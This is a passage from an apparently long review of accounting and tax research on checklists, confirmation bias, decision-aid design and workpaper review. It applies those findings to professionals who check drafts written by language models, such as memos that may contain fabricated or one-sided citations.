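Both differences are large, at nearly one standard deviation. The effect was stronger among auditors told that management had hired them than among those hired by an independent audit committee. The auditors hired by management were the strictest group without a checklist and the most lenient with one. van Rinsum and colleagues think a completed checklist puts auditors in a less critical frame of mind and gives them a justification for the answer their client would like. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), the journal version, puts more weight on the auditors' sense of being accountable to management.

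The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the lenient auditors were wrong. But the checklist gave them no information about the question they were answering, so it should not have changed their ratings.

Auditors marked some checklist items as missing, but the number they marked had no relation to how acceptable they found the accounting. Filling in the checklist may have reassured them more than their answers did, although a group of about 27 people is too small to rule out a modest relationship. The auditors didn't seem to notice any effect, since those with and without the checklist felt about equally able to judge objectively.

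### What people remember after filling in a form

Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel (2002), in *Auditors' memory for documented evidence*, compared auditors who recorded evidence about fraud on a prepared checklist with auditors who wrote it up in their own words. The two groups' assessments of risk did not differ, although writing might be expected to take more thought than ticking a box. The checklist users finished sooner and spent less time reviewing the evidence.

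The checklist users also recognised more of the evidence afterwards, despite spending less time on it. This may be because a recognition test suits people who have just read each item on a printed list. The result doesn't show that they would have recalled the items without a prompt, or that they understood them better.

The writers had a different advantage in that a higher proportion of what they recorded pointed towards fraud. A reviewer could probably see from these more selective notes what had worried the auditor, whereas a completed checklist gives paid holidays as much space as a weak board if both are on the list.

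Auditors generally recognised items they had documented more often than items they had not. A form therefore affects what people remember about a job as well as what they look for. They are more likely to forget evidence that has no place on the form, and they may not notice what is missing from a list that somebody else prepared.

### When compulsion helps

A compulsory form is most useful for facts that a person can look up and might otherwise skip. The questionnaires on fraud and internal controls both helped auditors in this way. A form is least useful when its answers are matters of degree, the user can see what result each answer will produce, and nobody checks the answers against the evidence. The user can then decide first and fill in the form to match.

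Kachelmeier and Messier's experiment suggests a remedy, which is to collect the inputs before the user sees the result. A firm could have auditors commit to their risk ratings, with a reason for each, before it calculates the sample size. The firm can still publish the formula, and hiding it might make people distrust it, as Davis's auditors may have distrusted a statistical model they couldn't check. Auditors who know the table well could still work backwards in their heads, but not by trial and error.

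Firms shouldn't forbid auditors from changing inputs after seeing the result, because a surprising result is sometimes the first sign that an input was wrong. Farewell suggests that the software could require an extra justification for these changes. Quietly changing an input would then be about as much trouble as openly disagreeing with the result, so an auditor would have less to gain from it.

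Even with better questions, firms would still have a legal reason to treat a form as a formality. The judges in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues assigned more liability to auditors who had used an aid only partly, so a firm has a motive to make sure every box is filled, whether or not anyone did the work it is meant to record.

### A sign-off form for AI output

These results are relevant to firms that require staff to complete a form before sending a memo drafted by a language model. None of the experiments tested such a form, so what follows is inference.

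Suppose the form sets the number of checks by the user's risk rating. A memo with 40 citations needs 5 checks if rated low risk, 15 if medium and all 40 if high. If 4 of the citations are fabricated and the user chooses citations at random, 5 checks will miss all four about 57 percent of the time, and 15 checks about 14 percent of the time. A tax adviser with ten minutes left before a deadline can see that "low" means 5 checks. The rating is her own opinion, so a reviewer would find it hard to dispute.

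The firm could base the rating on facts, such as the amount of tax at stake and whether the client will rely on the memo in a filing, instead of letting her choose it. It could also ask for entries that are hard to produce without doing the check. For example, it could replace a box marked "citations verified", which takes a second to tick, with a space for the sentence in the court's decision that supports the memo's claim. That space is hard to fill without opening the decision, unless the adviser asks the model for the sentence, which may be fabricated too.

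Even honest answers could do harm if the form covers only part of the job. An adviser might confirm that the cases exist and that the dates and quotations are accurate, then be more lenient about an aggressive tax position that the form doesn't cover. The Dutch auditors did something similar after confirming that a company's disclosures were complete. A firm could reduce this risk by having the adviser judge the tax position before she opens the form, so that her answers on the form don't influence her judgment.

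Omissions are harder to catch with a form. Most people will answer no to "Has the memo left out any relevant authority?" because they are not aware of one. The adviser could instead record where she searched for contrary decisions and what she found. A reviewer could then at least tell whether she had searched and found nothing or had not searched.

These experiments predict that a compulsory sign-off form will make professionals check language-model text more completely and uniformly for the specific facts the form lists. They also predict that some professionals will choose risk ratings to fit the amount of checking they already planned to do. Less firmly, they predict that a completed form will make people more willing to accept conclusions and omissions it did not cover.

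## Do tax professionals search fairly when they want a conclusion to be true?

A tax adviser usually knows which answer her client wants before she starts her research. Suppose a client has sold some land and hopes the profit will be taxed at the lower rate for investments rather than the higher rate for business income. The adviser gathers the facts of the sale, finds the relevant statutes, rulings and court decisions, compares them with those facts, and recommends how to report the profit.

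Bobek, Hageman and Hatfield (2010), in *The Role of Client Advocacy in the Development of Tax Professionals' Advice*, describe client advocacy as a primary responsibility of tax professionals. But decisions against the client also count in the test of substantial authority, so the adviser has to know both sides before arguing for one. The danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds or wants.

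### How a client's wish changes the research

Cloyd and Spilker ran the best-known test in 1999, with tax professionals who analysed a hypothetical client's problem. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The psychology behind good judgment* (2016), the professionals stressed research that supported the client's desired position and gave less consideration to equally relevant court cases against it. They did this even when the client's position was inappropriate. The one-sided search led them to overrate the support for the client's position, and so to make recommendations that were too aggressive. (An aggressive position is one that lowers the client's tax where the law is unclear.)

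The journal gives no figure for the size of the bias, but an invented example shows how it could do harm. Suppose twelve decisions are relevant, four for the client and eight against, and the adviser has time to read six. A balanced search would give her two for and four against. If she instead reads all four favourable decisions and only two of the others, she sees a two-to-one majority for the client, although the twelve decisions are two to one against. Even if she weighs the six she read honestly, she can still give bad advice.

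A client's wish can also affect the judgment directly (Kadous, Magro and Spilker, 2008, *Do effects of client preference on accounting professionals' information search*). Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* cites a 1993 study by Johnson in which tax professionals gave extra weight to court decisions that supported an aggressive position. In a 1995 study by Cuccia and colleagues, tax professionals interpreted the legal threshold in the client's favour.

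Some psychologists doubt that preferences distort the search at all. In three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people's preferences had no effect on which information they selected, and most said they tried to balance the good and the bad. But they interpreted what they found in favour of the option they preferred. Those participants had no client to please, which may explain why the results differ from those of the tax studies. For someone checking a language model's draft, bias in reading may matter as much as bias in searching, because the model has already done much of the searching.

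Tax advisers seem to be influenced by why a client wants a favourable result, even though the reason shouldn't affect the legal answer. Portland State University's *The Sympathy Factor* describes an experiment by Marshall, Prawitt and Spilker in which some clients needed a favourable result to help another person and others needed it for a selfish purpose that harmed someone. Tax professionals were more likely to favour the clients they felt sorry for.

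Tax professionals may show less confirmation bias when a client states a preference openly than when the client only implies it. Misra, Sugiri and colleagues (2020) found this difference in a test of 82 tax professionals, reported in *Information Search Behavior and Tax Consultants’ Recommendation*. Their explanation is that an open request reminds advisers of their professional norms.

### Supervisors and deadlines

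A junior adviser also has a supervisor to please. In *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals’ Information Search Behaviors*, Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012) gave 83 experienced tax professionals a simulated research task. They varied which position the client preferred and whether the supervisor initially believed the law could support it. They expected a more one-sided search when the supervisor agreed with the client.

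The results generally supported this prediction when the client had made a loss, but not when the client had made a gain, so they are fairly weak evidence that a sceptical supervisor makes the search fairer. In the same experiment, professionals who searched more one-sidedly rated the evidence for the client's position as stronger, and those who rated it as stronger recommended the position more firmly. These are correlations, but they fit the route from search to recommendation that Cloyd and Spilker proposed.

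Hatfield (2000), in *The effect of accountability on the evaluation of evidence*, found that accountants gave up their own first opinion for their supervisor's only when the supervisor's opinion favoured the client. So deference to the supervisor alone can't explain why they switched.

When people learn someone else's view also affects how they judge evidence. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) had auditors judge whether a company would survive. Those who learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence saw individual items as more consistent with that view than auditors who learned it afterwards, and their final judgments were closer to the partner's. The reader of a draft memo has a similar problem, since she usually sees its conclusion before reading any of the cases.

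Deadlines seem to make the search less fair. In an experiment reported in *The Interactive Effect of Time Pressure and Client Preference*, Ewing and Spilker (2021) found that time pressure led to confirmation bias in tax professionals' searches. This bias led them to rate the evidence for the client's position as stronger, which affected their recommendations.

Long and Basoglu (2016) report in *The impact of task interruption on tax accountants' professional judgment* that interruptions can have a similar effect. Interrupted professionals saw more support for an aggressive position and were more confident that they could defend it, but only if they were strongly committed to cutting the client's tax. Long and Basoglu think a person's main goal grows stronger relative to her other goals while she is away from the task. She learns nothing about the law from a phone call about another client,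 so she has no good reason to change her mind after it.

### An explanation helped and a checklist did not

*The Effects of Decision Aid Design on the Information Search Strategies* (Wheeler and Arunachalam, 2008) reports the experiment that bears most directly on decision aids. In it, 142 tax professionals made a recommendation to a client and then did tax research for them. The professionals tended to select cases that supported their own earlier recommendation, even when the client went on to take a different position.

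So professionals may be defending their own earlier answer as well as the client's interests. When that answer favors the client, both motives encourage a one-sided search, but this experiment suggests that the earlier answer alone can be enough to cause one.

Wheeler and Arunachalam tested two aids. A justification requirement reduced the number of supporting cases that professionals selected and the importance they gave those cases. A checklist for evaluating the relevant factors had no effect on how many supporting cases they selected, but it increased the importance they gave them.

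One explanation for the difference is effort. Misra, Sugiri and colleagues (2019), in *Accountability Pressure as Debiaser for Confirmation Bias in Information Search*, attribute confirmation bias to too little effort, and Kennedy had argued that accountability could reduce mistakes of that kind. In their experiment, also with 82 tax professionals, those under strong accountability pressure searched more deeply than those under weak pressure, and deeper searches led to more conservative recommendations. Conservative advice can still be wrong, because it can lead a client to pay more tax than the law requires.

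Effort doesn't explain why the checklist made things worse, because a checklist takes work too. The two aids may have directed that work differently. If an adviser has already told a client that his land sale was an investment, a checklist might ask how long he held the land, how often he sold other land and whether he advertised it. She can answer each question with her recommendation in mind, and the cases that match her answers will then look more important. If she has to explain herself to a colleague, she has to think about what the colleague might object to, and the most likely objection is an obvious case on the other side. This mechanism is a guess that the results fit but don't establish.

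It is a little surprising that justification helped, because these professionals had already committed to an answer. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests they would use the explanation to defend it. In the bond-rating experiment, written justification made auditors rely less on a useful formula. But those auditors had nothing further to look up, whereas a tax adviser who works harder can find a decision she hadn't read.

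The effect of a justification requirement also depends on which answers people must justify. Jones, Brown and Wheeler (2001), in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid*, found that having to justify every answer improved performance when people had no aid, but not when they had one. Having to justify only disagreements with an aid made people agree with it more. They also found partial evidence that people performed better when they had to justify only disagreements than when they had to justify every answer, so this requirement could be useful when the aid is reliable. But if a language model sometimes invents cases, a firm that requires an explanation only from people who reject its draft would discourage the objections the firm most needs.

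### Taxpayers with a chatbot

Swider tested whether people are more receptive to tax advice they want to hear, including advice from AI. The 302 participants were American adults with an interest or background in running a business. They read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who buys lunch at a café during video calls with clients and wonders whether the meals are deductible. Swider told everyone that the chance of a tax audit was below 1 percent.

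Four groups of participants read a reply from either a certified public accountant (CPA) or an AI chatbot. Both sources' replies used the same words to describe the question as a grey area, then concluded either that the meals were deductible or that they weren't. A fifth group read the same description of the law without a recommendation. Participants predicted what Alex would do, on a scale from −10 (certain not to deduct the meals) to 10 (certain to deduct them). Those who had read advice also rated how likely Alex was to rely on it, from 0 to 10.

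| Advice | Expected decision (−10 to 10) | Expected reliance (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | (not asked) |
| CPA: deductible | 7.97 | 8.86 |
| Chatbot: deductible | 6.63 | 7.77 |
| CPA: not deductible | −2.03 | 6.20 |
| Chatbot: not deductible | −1.80 | 6.05 |

Participants expected Alex to rely more on a chatbot with good news than on an accountant with bad news. The content of the advice changed the reliance rating by about 2.2 points on average, while its source changed the rating by about 0.6. Participants trusted the accountant more because they thought accountants knew more about tax and were more committed to reducing it.

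The reliance rating probably overstates the pull of welcome advice, though. People without any advice already leaned towards the deduction, so some of those who seemed to rely on a yes would have said yes anyway. By a rough measure based on the predicted decisions, participants followed the chatbot about equally in both directions. Its yes moved the average 2.67 of a possible 6.03 points towards the top of the scale (44 percent), and its no moved the average 5.77 of a possible 13.97 points towards the bottom (41 percent). For the accountant, the figures were 66 percent for a yes and 43 percent for a no.

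Swider's study is weaker evidence about professionals than the experiments on tax research. Most taxpayers don't know which legal sources carry weight, and these participants couldn't look any up, so the study measured whether they accepted advice rather than how well they checked it. They also predicted the behaviour of a fictional person instead of making their own decisions. Professionals, moreover, have training, a reputation to protect and often a reviewer.

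Amberger, Eberhartinger and Kasper (2023), in *Tax-Rate Biases in Tax Decisions*, found that under time pressure, 62 tax professionals were about as likely as 303 students to focus too much on tax rates and too little on the more complicated question of what is taxable. That mistake comes more from complexity than from wishful thinking, so it doesn't show that professionals and taxpayers are equally prone to believe good news.

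### A draft with the answer the client wants

Suppose an adviser asks a language model whether her client can deduct a payment. The draft answer is yes, with citations to five court decisions. One of the five doesn't exist, and the draft omits two real decisions against the deduction. The adviser hopes the draft is right because the client would be pleased and she could finish work on time.

Her hopes will probably make her more likely to miss the contrary decisions than the false citation. Fear of blame gives even a determined advocate a reason to look up the five decisions the draft cites. But a search for contrary decisions can only bring bad news, and the professionals in Cloyd and Spilker's experiment neglected that part of the research. If she checks only what is in the draft, she may remove the false citation and send out a memo that is still badly one-sided.

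The closest experimental parallel is *The Influence of Biased Tax Research Memoranda on Supervisors' Initial Judgments* (Barrick, Cloyd and Spilker, 2004). Supervisors reviewed memos about a client's position that had no realistic possibility of a successful defence. A biased memo that wrongly supported the position persuaded them more than a biased memo that correctly rejected it. They noticed the bias, since they asked for more rework from staff who had written biased memos. When memos rejected the position, supervisors also found an unbiased memo more persuasive than a biased one.

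Other evidence is more encouraging. Hatfield (2001), in *The Effect of Staff Accountant Objectivity in the Review and Decision Process*, found that managers and partners gave more weight to staff research reports that contradicted their first opinion than to reports that confirmed it. Marshall (2021), in *Mitigating advocacy bias*, compared 75 tax professionals in the roles of preparer and reviewer and found that the reviewers were significantly less likely to favour the client. But an adviser who tells the model what the client wants and then checks its draft is partly a preparer. A colleague seeing the draft for the first time would be closer to Marshall's reviewers.

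How thoroughly people check work may also depend on who they think produced it. In *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, a dissertation, staff from five of the largest accounting firms reviewed memos for clients. When a client had asked for the work, reviewers spent less time and looked at fewer authorities if the memo came from the firm's national tax office than if it came from local staff. They saw work that the firm itself had proposed as more prone to bias, and they checked the national office's memos most thoroughly in that case. Staff may therefore check a language model's output less if their firm presents the model as an expert, unless they have a reason to be suspicious.

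Uneven checking can bias a firm's advice even if the model's mistakes are evenly split. Suppose the model reaches the wrong conclusion in 100 memos, 50 in the client's favour and 50 against. If advisers catch 80 percent of the unwelcome mistakes but only 40 percent of the welcome ones, 10 wrong memos against clients and 30 in their favour will remain. These rates are invented, but the remaining mistakes would favour clients whenever advisers caught a smaller share of the welcome ones.

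This evidence predicts that professionals will check a language model's draft less critically when it supports the conclusion their client wants, and that they will miss omitted contrary cases more often than fabricated supporting ones. It also predicts, less firmly, that having to justify the conclusion will make their search fairer and that a checklist of factors will not.

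## Which design features changed how people searched and checked?

A justification requirement and a checklist had different effects on tax research, which suggests that what an aid asks of its user matters. Researchers have varied several design details, including when the advice appears, whether it comes with reasons, and whether users helped build the aid.

Some design features may increase appropriate reliance, which somebody checking a language model's draft needs, while others may only increase reliance overall. Many of the experiments did not measure the two separately.

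### Advice before or after the evidence

Roberts (2002), in *The Effects of Decision Aid Recommendations on Users' Cognitive Processes*, asked 197 accounting and business students how likely a company was to run into financial trouble. They had 14 financial ratios, half mildly good and half mildly bad, so the ratios together suggested neither low nor high risk. They also received made-up advice, presented as the output of a statistical model, that the risk was either low or high.

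Some students saw the advice before the ratios. Others saw it after the ratios but before they looked up further details, and the rest saw it at the end. Every student had to look up details on exactly six ratios.

Roberts scored this search in two ways. The simple score added one point for each favourable ratio and subtracted one for each unfavourable ratio. The weighted score also added and subtracted, but the first ratio a student looked up counted for six points, the second for five, and so on. A student who looked up three favourable ratios and then three unfavourable ones would get 0 on the simple score but 6 + 5 + 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 9 on the weighted score.

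On the weighted score, students who saw the advice before the ratios leaned towards ratios that agreed with it, while those who saw it afterwards leaned towards ratios that disagreed. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and did not appear on the simple score. The timing may have changed what students looked at first, but there is little sign that it changed the overall balance.

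On a scale from 0 to 100, the students put the risk at 43 on average after advice that it was low and at 69 after advice that it was high. The timing of the advice made no reliable difference to these final judgments. By contrast, the auditors in Wilks's experiment ended up closer to a partner's view if they learned it first. Even without an effect on final judgments, reading order could matter to a tax adviser who has time to read only two of the six decisions she has found.

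Roberts attributes the search for disagreement to professional scepticism. That explanation seems doubtful for students, who may just have wanted to look again at the ratios that didn't fit the advice.

### Remembering figures that were never there

The advice also affected what people remembered. In a separate experiment, Roberts gave 64 accounting students the same ratios and advice but no chance to look anything up. At the end, the students read statements about the company, some of them new, and said which had been in the original data.

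| Advice the student received | Accepted new statements that fitted the advice | Accepted new statements that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| High risk | 50.0% | 8.9% |
| Both groups together | 41.0% | 7.4% |

The pattern appeared with both kinds of advice, so the explanation can't be that bad news is easier to remember. Roberts thinks the advice gave students a good or bad feeling about the company, and they rebuilt the forgotten figures to match. They may also have been guessing. A student who forgot a ratio but remembered that the company was supposed to be in trouble might reasonably pick the worse figure. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and a group without advice in the larger experiment behaved too oddly to serve as a comparison.

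Advice given before students saw the ratios distorted their memory about as much as advice given afterward, so changing the order doesn't seem to protect memory. Roberts had expected early advice to do less harm because students would have no memories of the ratios to distort.

Either explanation is a reason to check a model's draft against the source instead of relying on memory. If a memo says the client held some land for nine years, an adviser who read the file last week may feel that she remembers that figure, but she should still look it up in the file.

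### Explanations

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system that looked for odd figures in a company's accounts. The system offered three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the steps that led to a conclusion, a justification gave the reasons for those steps, and a strategy explanation described the system's overall plan.

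Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions. Justifications changed their attitudes the most, and Hayes notes that auditors also asked for them most often.

Ye and Johnson's results concern acceptance, so they don't settle whether the auditors would also have believed a wrong conclusion more strongly, but other research suggests that they could have. Roberts cites a 1983 study by Sherman and colleagues in which people who explained a hypothetical outcome came to think it more likely. In a 1980 study by Anderson and colleagues, people kept much of their belief even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Kowalczyk and Wolfe found in 1998 that an expert system's recommendation kept influencing people despite contrary evidence.

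Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where judgments have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do the most damage in those same fields.

An explanation can still help people catch a mistake if it contains something they can check. Suppose a system says that a client's sales fell because it closed two shops. An auditor who saw both shops open last week will trust the conclusion less after reading that explanation. If the system had instead produced a fluent paragraph about difficult trading conditions, she would have had nothing to check.

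*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, also reports that justifications improved people's opinion of a system, even on matters the justifications didn't affect, such as ease of use. Having to press a single key to see an explanation seemed to influence whether people looked at it. A firm that wants its staff to compare a memo's claims with the sources might therefore do better to display the relevant passage beside each claim than to link to it. This is an inference from research on explanations, and staff could still ignore a displayed passage.

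### A hand in building the aid

People also trust an aid more when they have helped to make it. Hayes describes a 1998 experiment by Whitecotton and Butler in which 112 students predicted bond ratings. Some chose which information the aid would use, and others received the best available version of the aid. Those who chose relied more on the aid's advice, but the predictions became less accurate.

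The likely reason is that students chose worse information than the designers did. Suppose the best version of an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people follow it 80 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. They will get 68 cases right. If the version they design themselves is right in only 65 cases, following it every time will get them only 65.

A tax adviser does something similar when she chooses the documents a language model will work from. If she leaves out a court decision she doesn't know about, the model may leave it out too. She may also trust the model's memo more because she picked the sources herself.

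Being able to experiment with an aid can also lead people to overestimate how much it helps. In a 1994 study by Davis and Kottemann, 45 managers planned production and staffing, some with a tool that showed what would happen if they changed a number. According to Hayes, the tool didn't improve their plans, but the managers who used it overestimated how useful it was, even after seeing their results. In a related experiment that year with 26 business students, those with the tool did no better than the others but thought they had.

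Someone who rewords a request to a language model five times and gets a slightly better memo each time could easily get the same impression, even though she has worked on the memo without checking any of it.

### A system that asks questions

An interactive aid had better results in an experiment on fraud. *Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining and colleagues, 1997) compared auditors who had a checklist, a statistical model, an expert system or no aid, with 93 participants according to Hayes. The statistical model gave only a suggested fraud risk assessment, while the expert system worked through the case in a dialogue with the auditor.

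Auditors with the expert system were best at distinguishing cases with different levels of fraud risk, followed by those with the statistical model. The expert-system group also chose more consistent follow-up work than the statistical-model group.

Eining and colleagues designed the system's dialogue to engage auditors and make them rely on the system more, and they argue that auditors did better because of this greater reliance. Their experiment comes closer to measuring good judgment than most of the experiments reviewed here, because auditors could not succeed by rating every company as risky.

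But an auditor who copied a good system would also distinguish the cases well, so the result doesn't show that dialogue helps people notice when a system is wrong. The expert system and the statistical model also differed in more than their dialogue. A cleaner test would give two groups the same assessments and have only one group answer questions before receiving them.

The questions may have helped by making auditors go back to the evidence. An auditor who is asked whether a company's managers are under pressure to meet a profit target has to look for signs of it to answer. In a chat with a language model, the person often asks the questions instead and the model answers, so the chat may hold her attention without making her look at anything else.

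### Feedback about the user

Sieck and Arkes gave students feedback on their overconfidence without changing the aid. With feedback, students matched the juror equation in 87 percent of cases instead of 78, and were right in 68 percent instead of 64.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that feedback made students agree with the equation more often, but not more selectively. The equation was right in about 74 percent of new cases. If it was equally accurate in this test, students without feedback agreed with it in about 78 percent of the cases where it was right and 77 percent of those where it was wrong. With feedback, both figures rose to about 87 percent. Their scores improved because the equation was usually right, so the same feedback could have lowered their scores if the equation had been less accurate.

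Asking people to assess their own accuracy also made them look at the equation more. In the second of the three experiments, some participants had to stop after every 40 cases and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In a later round without these questions, they opened the equation's prediction in about 44 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the other participants.

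The people who had answered the questions were still as overconfident as everyone else and hardly more accurate. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the questions had made them look at the equation often enough to get used to it. In general, people who disliked statistics opened the equation less, but this dislike made no difference among those who had answered the questions.

A firm could count how often its staff open the sources behind a memo, and the count could rise without anyone catching more mistakes.

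### Asking what a test would miss

The most useful prompt for checking had auditors criticise a test before they saw its result. In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) gave audit seniors a bank's reported interest income and a simple test of it. The test multiplied the average of the year's opening and closing loan balances by the average interest rate.

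This is a weak test because balances can change during the year. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans at the start and end of the year but an average of $120 million over the whole year. At 6 percent, the test predicts income of $6 million, while the true figure is $7.2 million. If the bank reports $6.1 million, that figure will pass the test even though $1.1 million is missing.

In the first experiment, 65 audit seniors did this kind of calculation. The researchers rearranged the quarterly figures so that half the auditors found a large difference from the reported income and half found only a small one. Both groups did the same test, and the underlying facts, which were also the same, suggested that the income was materially misstated. The auditors rated the strength of the test's evidence from 1 to 7. They then did a more detailed test, by quarter and type of loan, and rated the first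 test again.

| Result of the first test | First rating of its strength | Rating after the detailed test | Estimated chance of misstatement after the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference, nothing wrong | 3.9 | 2.7 | 11% |
| Large difference | 2.9 | 2.8 | 41% |

Auditors thought the test was stronger when its result was favorable. Once they had seen a better test, the two groups agreed that the first one was weak. Surprise at finding a misstatement doesn't fully explain the drop in ratings, because auditors in another group lowered their rating from 3.7 to 3.1 even when the detailed test confirmed that nothing was wrong.

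Glover and colleagues also asked 68 other auditors which result they would rather see, and 56 preferred no significant difference. Most of the 56 said it would mean less work.

The second experiment used only the version with good news. Before calculating anything, half of the 84 seniors had to list at least one weakness of the test as the audit team had used it the year before. They rated the test's strength at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for seniors who made no list. The 3.3 is still higher than the ratings from auditors who did the better test, so the prompt probably removed only part of the problem.

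The list made almost no difference for 90 graduate students, who gave ratings of 2.8 with it and 2.9 without it. Their ratings were already low but could have gone lower, since they fell to about 1.8 after the detailed test. Glover and colleagues conclude that the prompt works by reminding people of what they already know, and that the students didn't yet know enough about what makes such a test weak.

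The auditors were rating evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have found the misstatement. But doubting a weak test is a necessary step, and this prompt didn't depend on a suspicious test result.

The same problem could easily arise with a language model. An adviser might be reassured when she asks the model to check its own citations and its output lists no problems, or when she searches one database for decisions against her client and finds none. Before running either check, she could write down what it would miss, such as decisions that describe the same issue in different words. The list should help an experienced adviser more than a new one.

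What people reflect on matters as much as whether they reflect. The writing exercise in the 2026 experiments by Peecher and colleagues made auditors more accepting of AI-supported advice but did not direct them to its possible faults. A firm that wants its staff to check a draft would need to ask them questions about the draft itself.

### A general warning

The simplest feature is a message telling people to be careful. Septiari and Goedono, in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, tested such warnings on 78 accounting students doing an audit task. They framed the task positively or negatively, since people often respond differently to a 90 percent chance that a figure is right than to a 10 percent chance that it is wrong. Warnings reduced the effect of this framing on how much students relied on an aid, and a weak warning worked as well as a strong one.

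Septiari and Goedono acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance separately. Their result shows that warnings made students less sensitive to wording, but it does not show that the students became better at rejecting bad advice. A permanent notice that a model can make mistakes also differs from a message in a single experiment, because people see the notice every day and may stop reading it.

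### More reliance or better reliance

*The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on the aid less. The members may have used the list to start a discussion and then thought of points that weren't on it, but the result doesn't establish that.

| Feature | Reliance on the aid or test | Quality of judgment |
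|---|---|---|
| Justifications (Ye and Johnson) | Greater acceptance | Not established |
| Choosing the aid's information (Whitecotton and Butler) | Higher | Lower accuracy |
| Dialogue (Eining and colleagues) | Higher, by their account | Better at distinguishing levels of risk |
| Feedback on overconfidence (Sieck and Arkes) | Higher | Higher accuracy, probably without more selectivity |
| Listing a test's weaknesses (Glover and colleagues) | Less faith in a weak test | More realistic ratings, among auditors only |
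| Group discussion (Alon and Dwyer) | Lower | Better decisions |

Even accuracy can be misleading when most of a draft is true. Suppose a memo contains 90 true statements and 10 false ones, and a reviewer accepts 80 percent of the true statements and 40 percent of the false ones. She makes 22 mistakes, rejecting 18 true statements and accepting 4 false ones. If adding explanations makes her accept 90 percent of the true statements and 70 percent of the false ones, she makes only 16 mistakes, but 7 false statements reach the client instead of 4. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why a researcher testing such a feature has to include false statements and count the mistakes on them separately.

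This evidence predicts that when professionals check a language model's text, persuasive explanations and helping to shape the draft will increase their trust in the fabricated or incomplete parts as well as the sound ones. It also predicts that naming what a check could miss will make experienced people less easily reassured by that check. A much more tentative prediction is that people will look at contrary evidence sooner if they read the evidence before the model's conclusion.

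## How many errors do reviewers of finished work find?

Reviewing a finished document is a bigger job than deciding whether to accept one answer from a formula or an expert system, because any line in the document could be wrong. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, estimate that audit managers spend more than half their time on this kind of review.

In experiments with seeded errors since the 1990s, a single reviewer has usually found about half of them or fewer.

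### Layers of review

In audit firms, a senior or manager usually reviews a workpaper in detail, and more senior people then review it more generally. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, lists what the detailed reviewer must consider besides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The workpaper must be legible, coherent, arithmetically correct and consistent with what the team found elsewhere. The reviewer must also judge whether the client and the preparer were knowledgeable and truthful.

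Reviewing finished work is the closest older parallel to checking a language model's draft, since in both cases the reviewer did not see the document being produced. Going Concern, a news site for accountants, quotes the PCAOB as saying supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other work.

Some firms are already trying to hand much more of the preparation to AI. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* (Ingham, 2026) describes a pilot in which dozens of KPMG's AI agents checked the accounts of a mid-sized British listed company while its own staff did the normal audit. KPMG's UK head of audit said the two matched in most cases and called the approach "AI-enabled, human assured". *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the AI examined some issues in more depth than the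 firm's accountants, but that people still had to intervene. Neither article reports how many of the agents' mistakes a human reviewer would have caught.

Reviewing someone else's work seems to make people more critical, which is some reason to expect reviewers to be good at finding errors, although it doesn't mean they find most of them. Ballou describes a 1993 experiment by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers remembered more of the evidence against a preparer's conclusion than the evidence for it. Ismail and Trotman found that reviewers thought of more alternative explanations than preparers did.

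### Who finds which errors

Researchers divide the planted errors into two kinds, mechanical and conceptual. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) defines a mechanical error as a wrong calculation, or a number copied wrongly when the right one is in the file. Finding one takes little judgment. A conceptual error, which takes a lot of judgment to find, is a misapplied procedure or a misread result, and it may lead the team to skip work it should have done.

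Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, planted mechanical and conceptual errors in workpapers about a canoe company's investments. In one of the mechanical errors, a proposed correction reversed the debit and credit. In one of the conceptual errors, the preparer had signed off on checking the year-end value of some short-term debt, but had only checked what the company paid for it. That test could not establish the year-end value, even if every figure in it was correct.

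The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. Carrasco also counted the presence of shares from outside the S&P 500 index as a mechanical error, though a reviewer might have to look up which shares are in the index.

According to Gold and colleagues, Ramsay found in 1994 that managers were better at finding conceptual errors and seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, between seniors and staff auditors. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found the pattern for managers and seniors again, but only when they reviewed work in the industry they specialised in.

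| Experiment | Better at mechanical errors | Better at conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsay | Seniors | Managers |
| Harding and Trotman | Staff auditors | Seniors |
| Owhoso and colleagues | Seniors | Managers |

Seniors appear on both sides of the table, so being good at finding mechanical errors isn't a fixed trait of a rank. Harding and Trotman think people look for more conceptual problems as they are promoted. A manager may miss a reversed debit because she is thinking about whether the test made sense, even though she would see it at once if asked to check.

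### Is half a fair figure?

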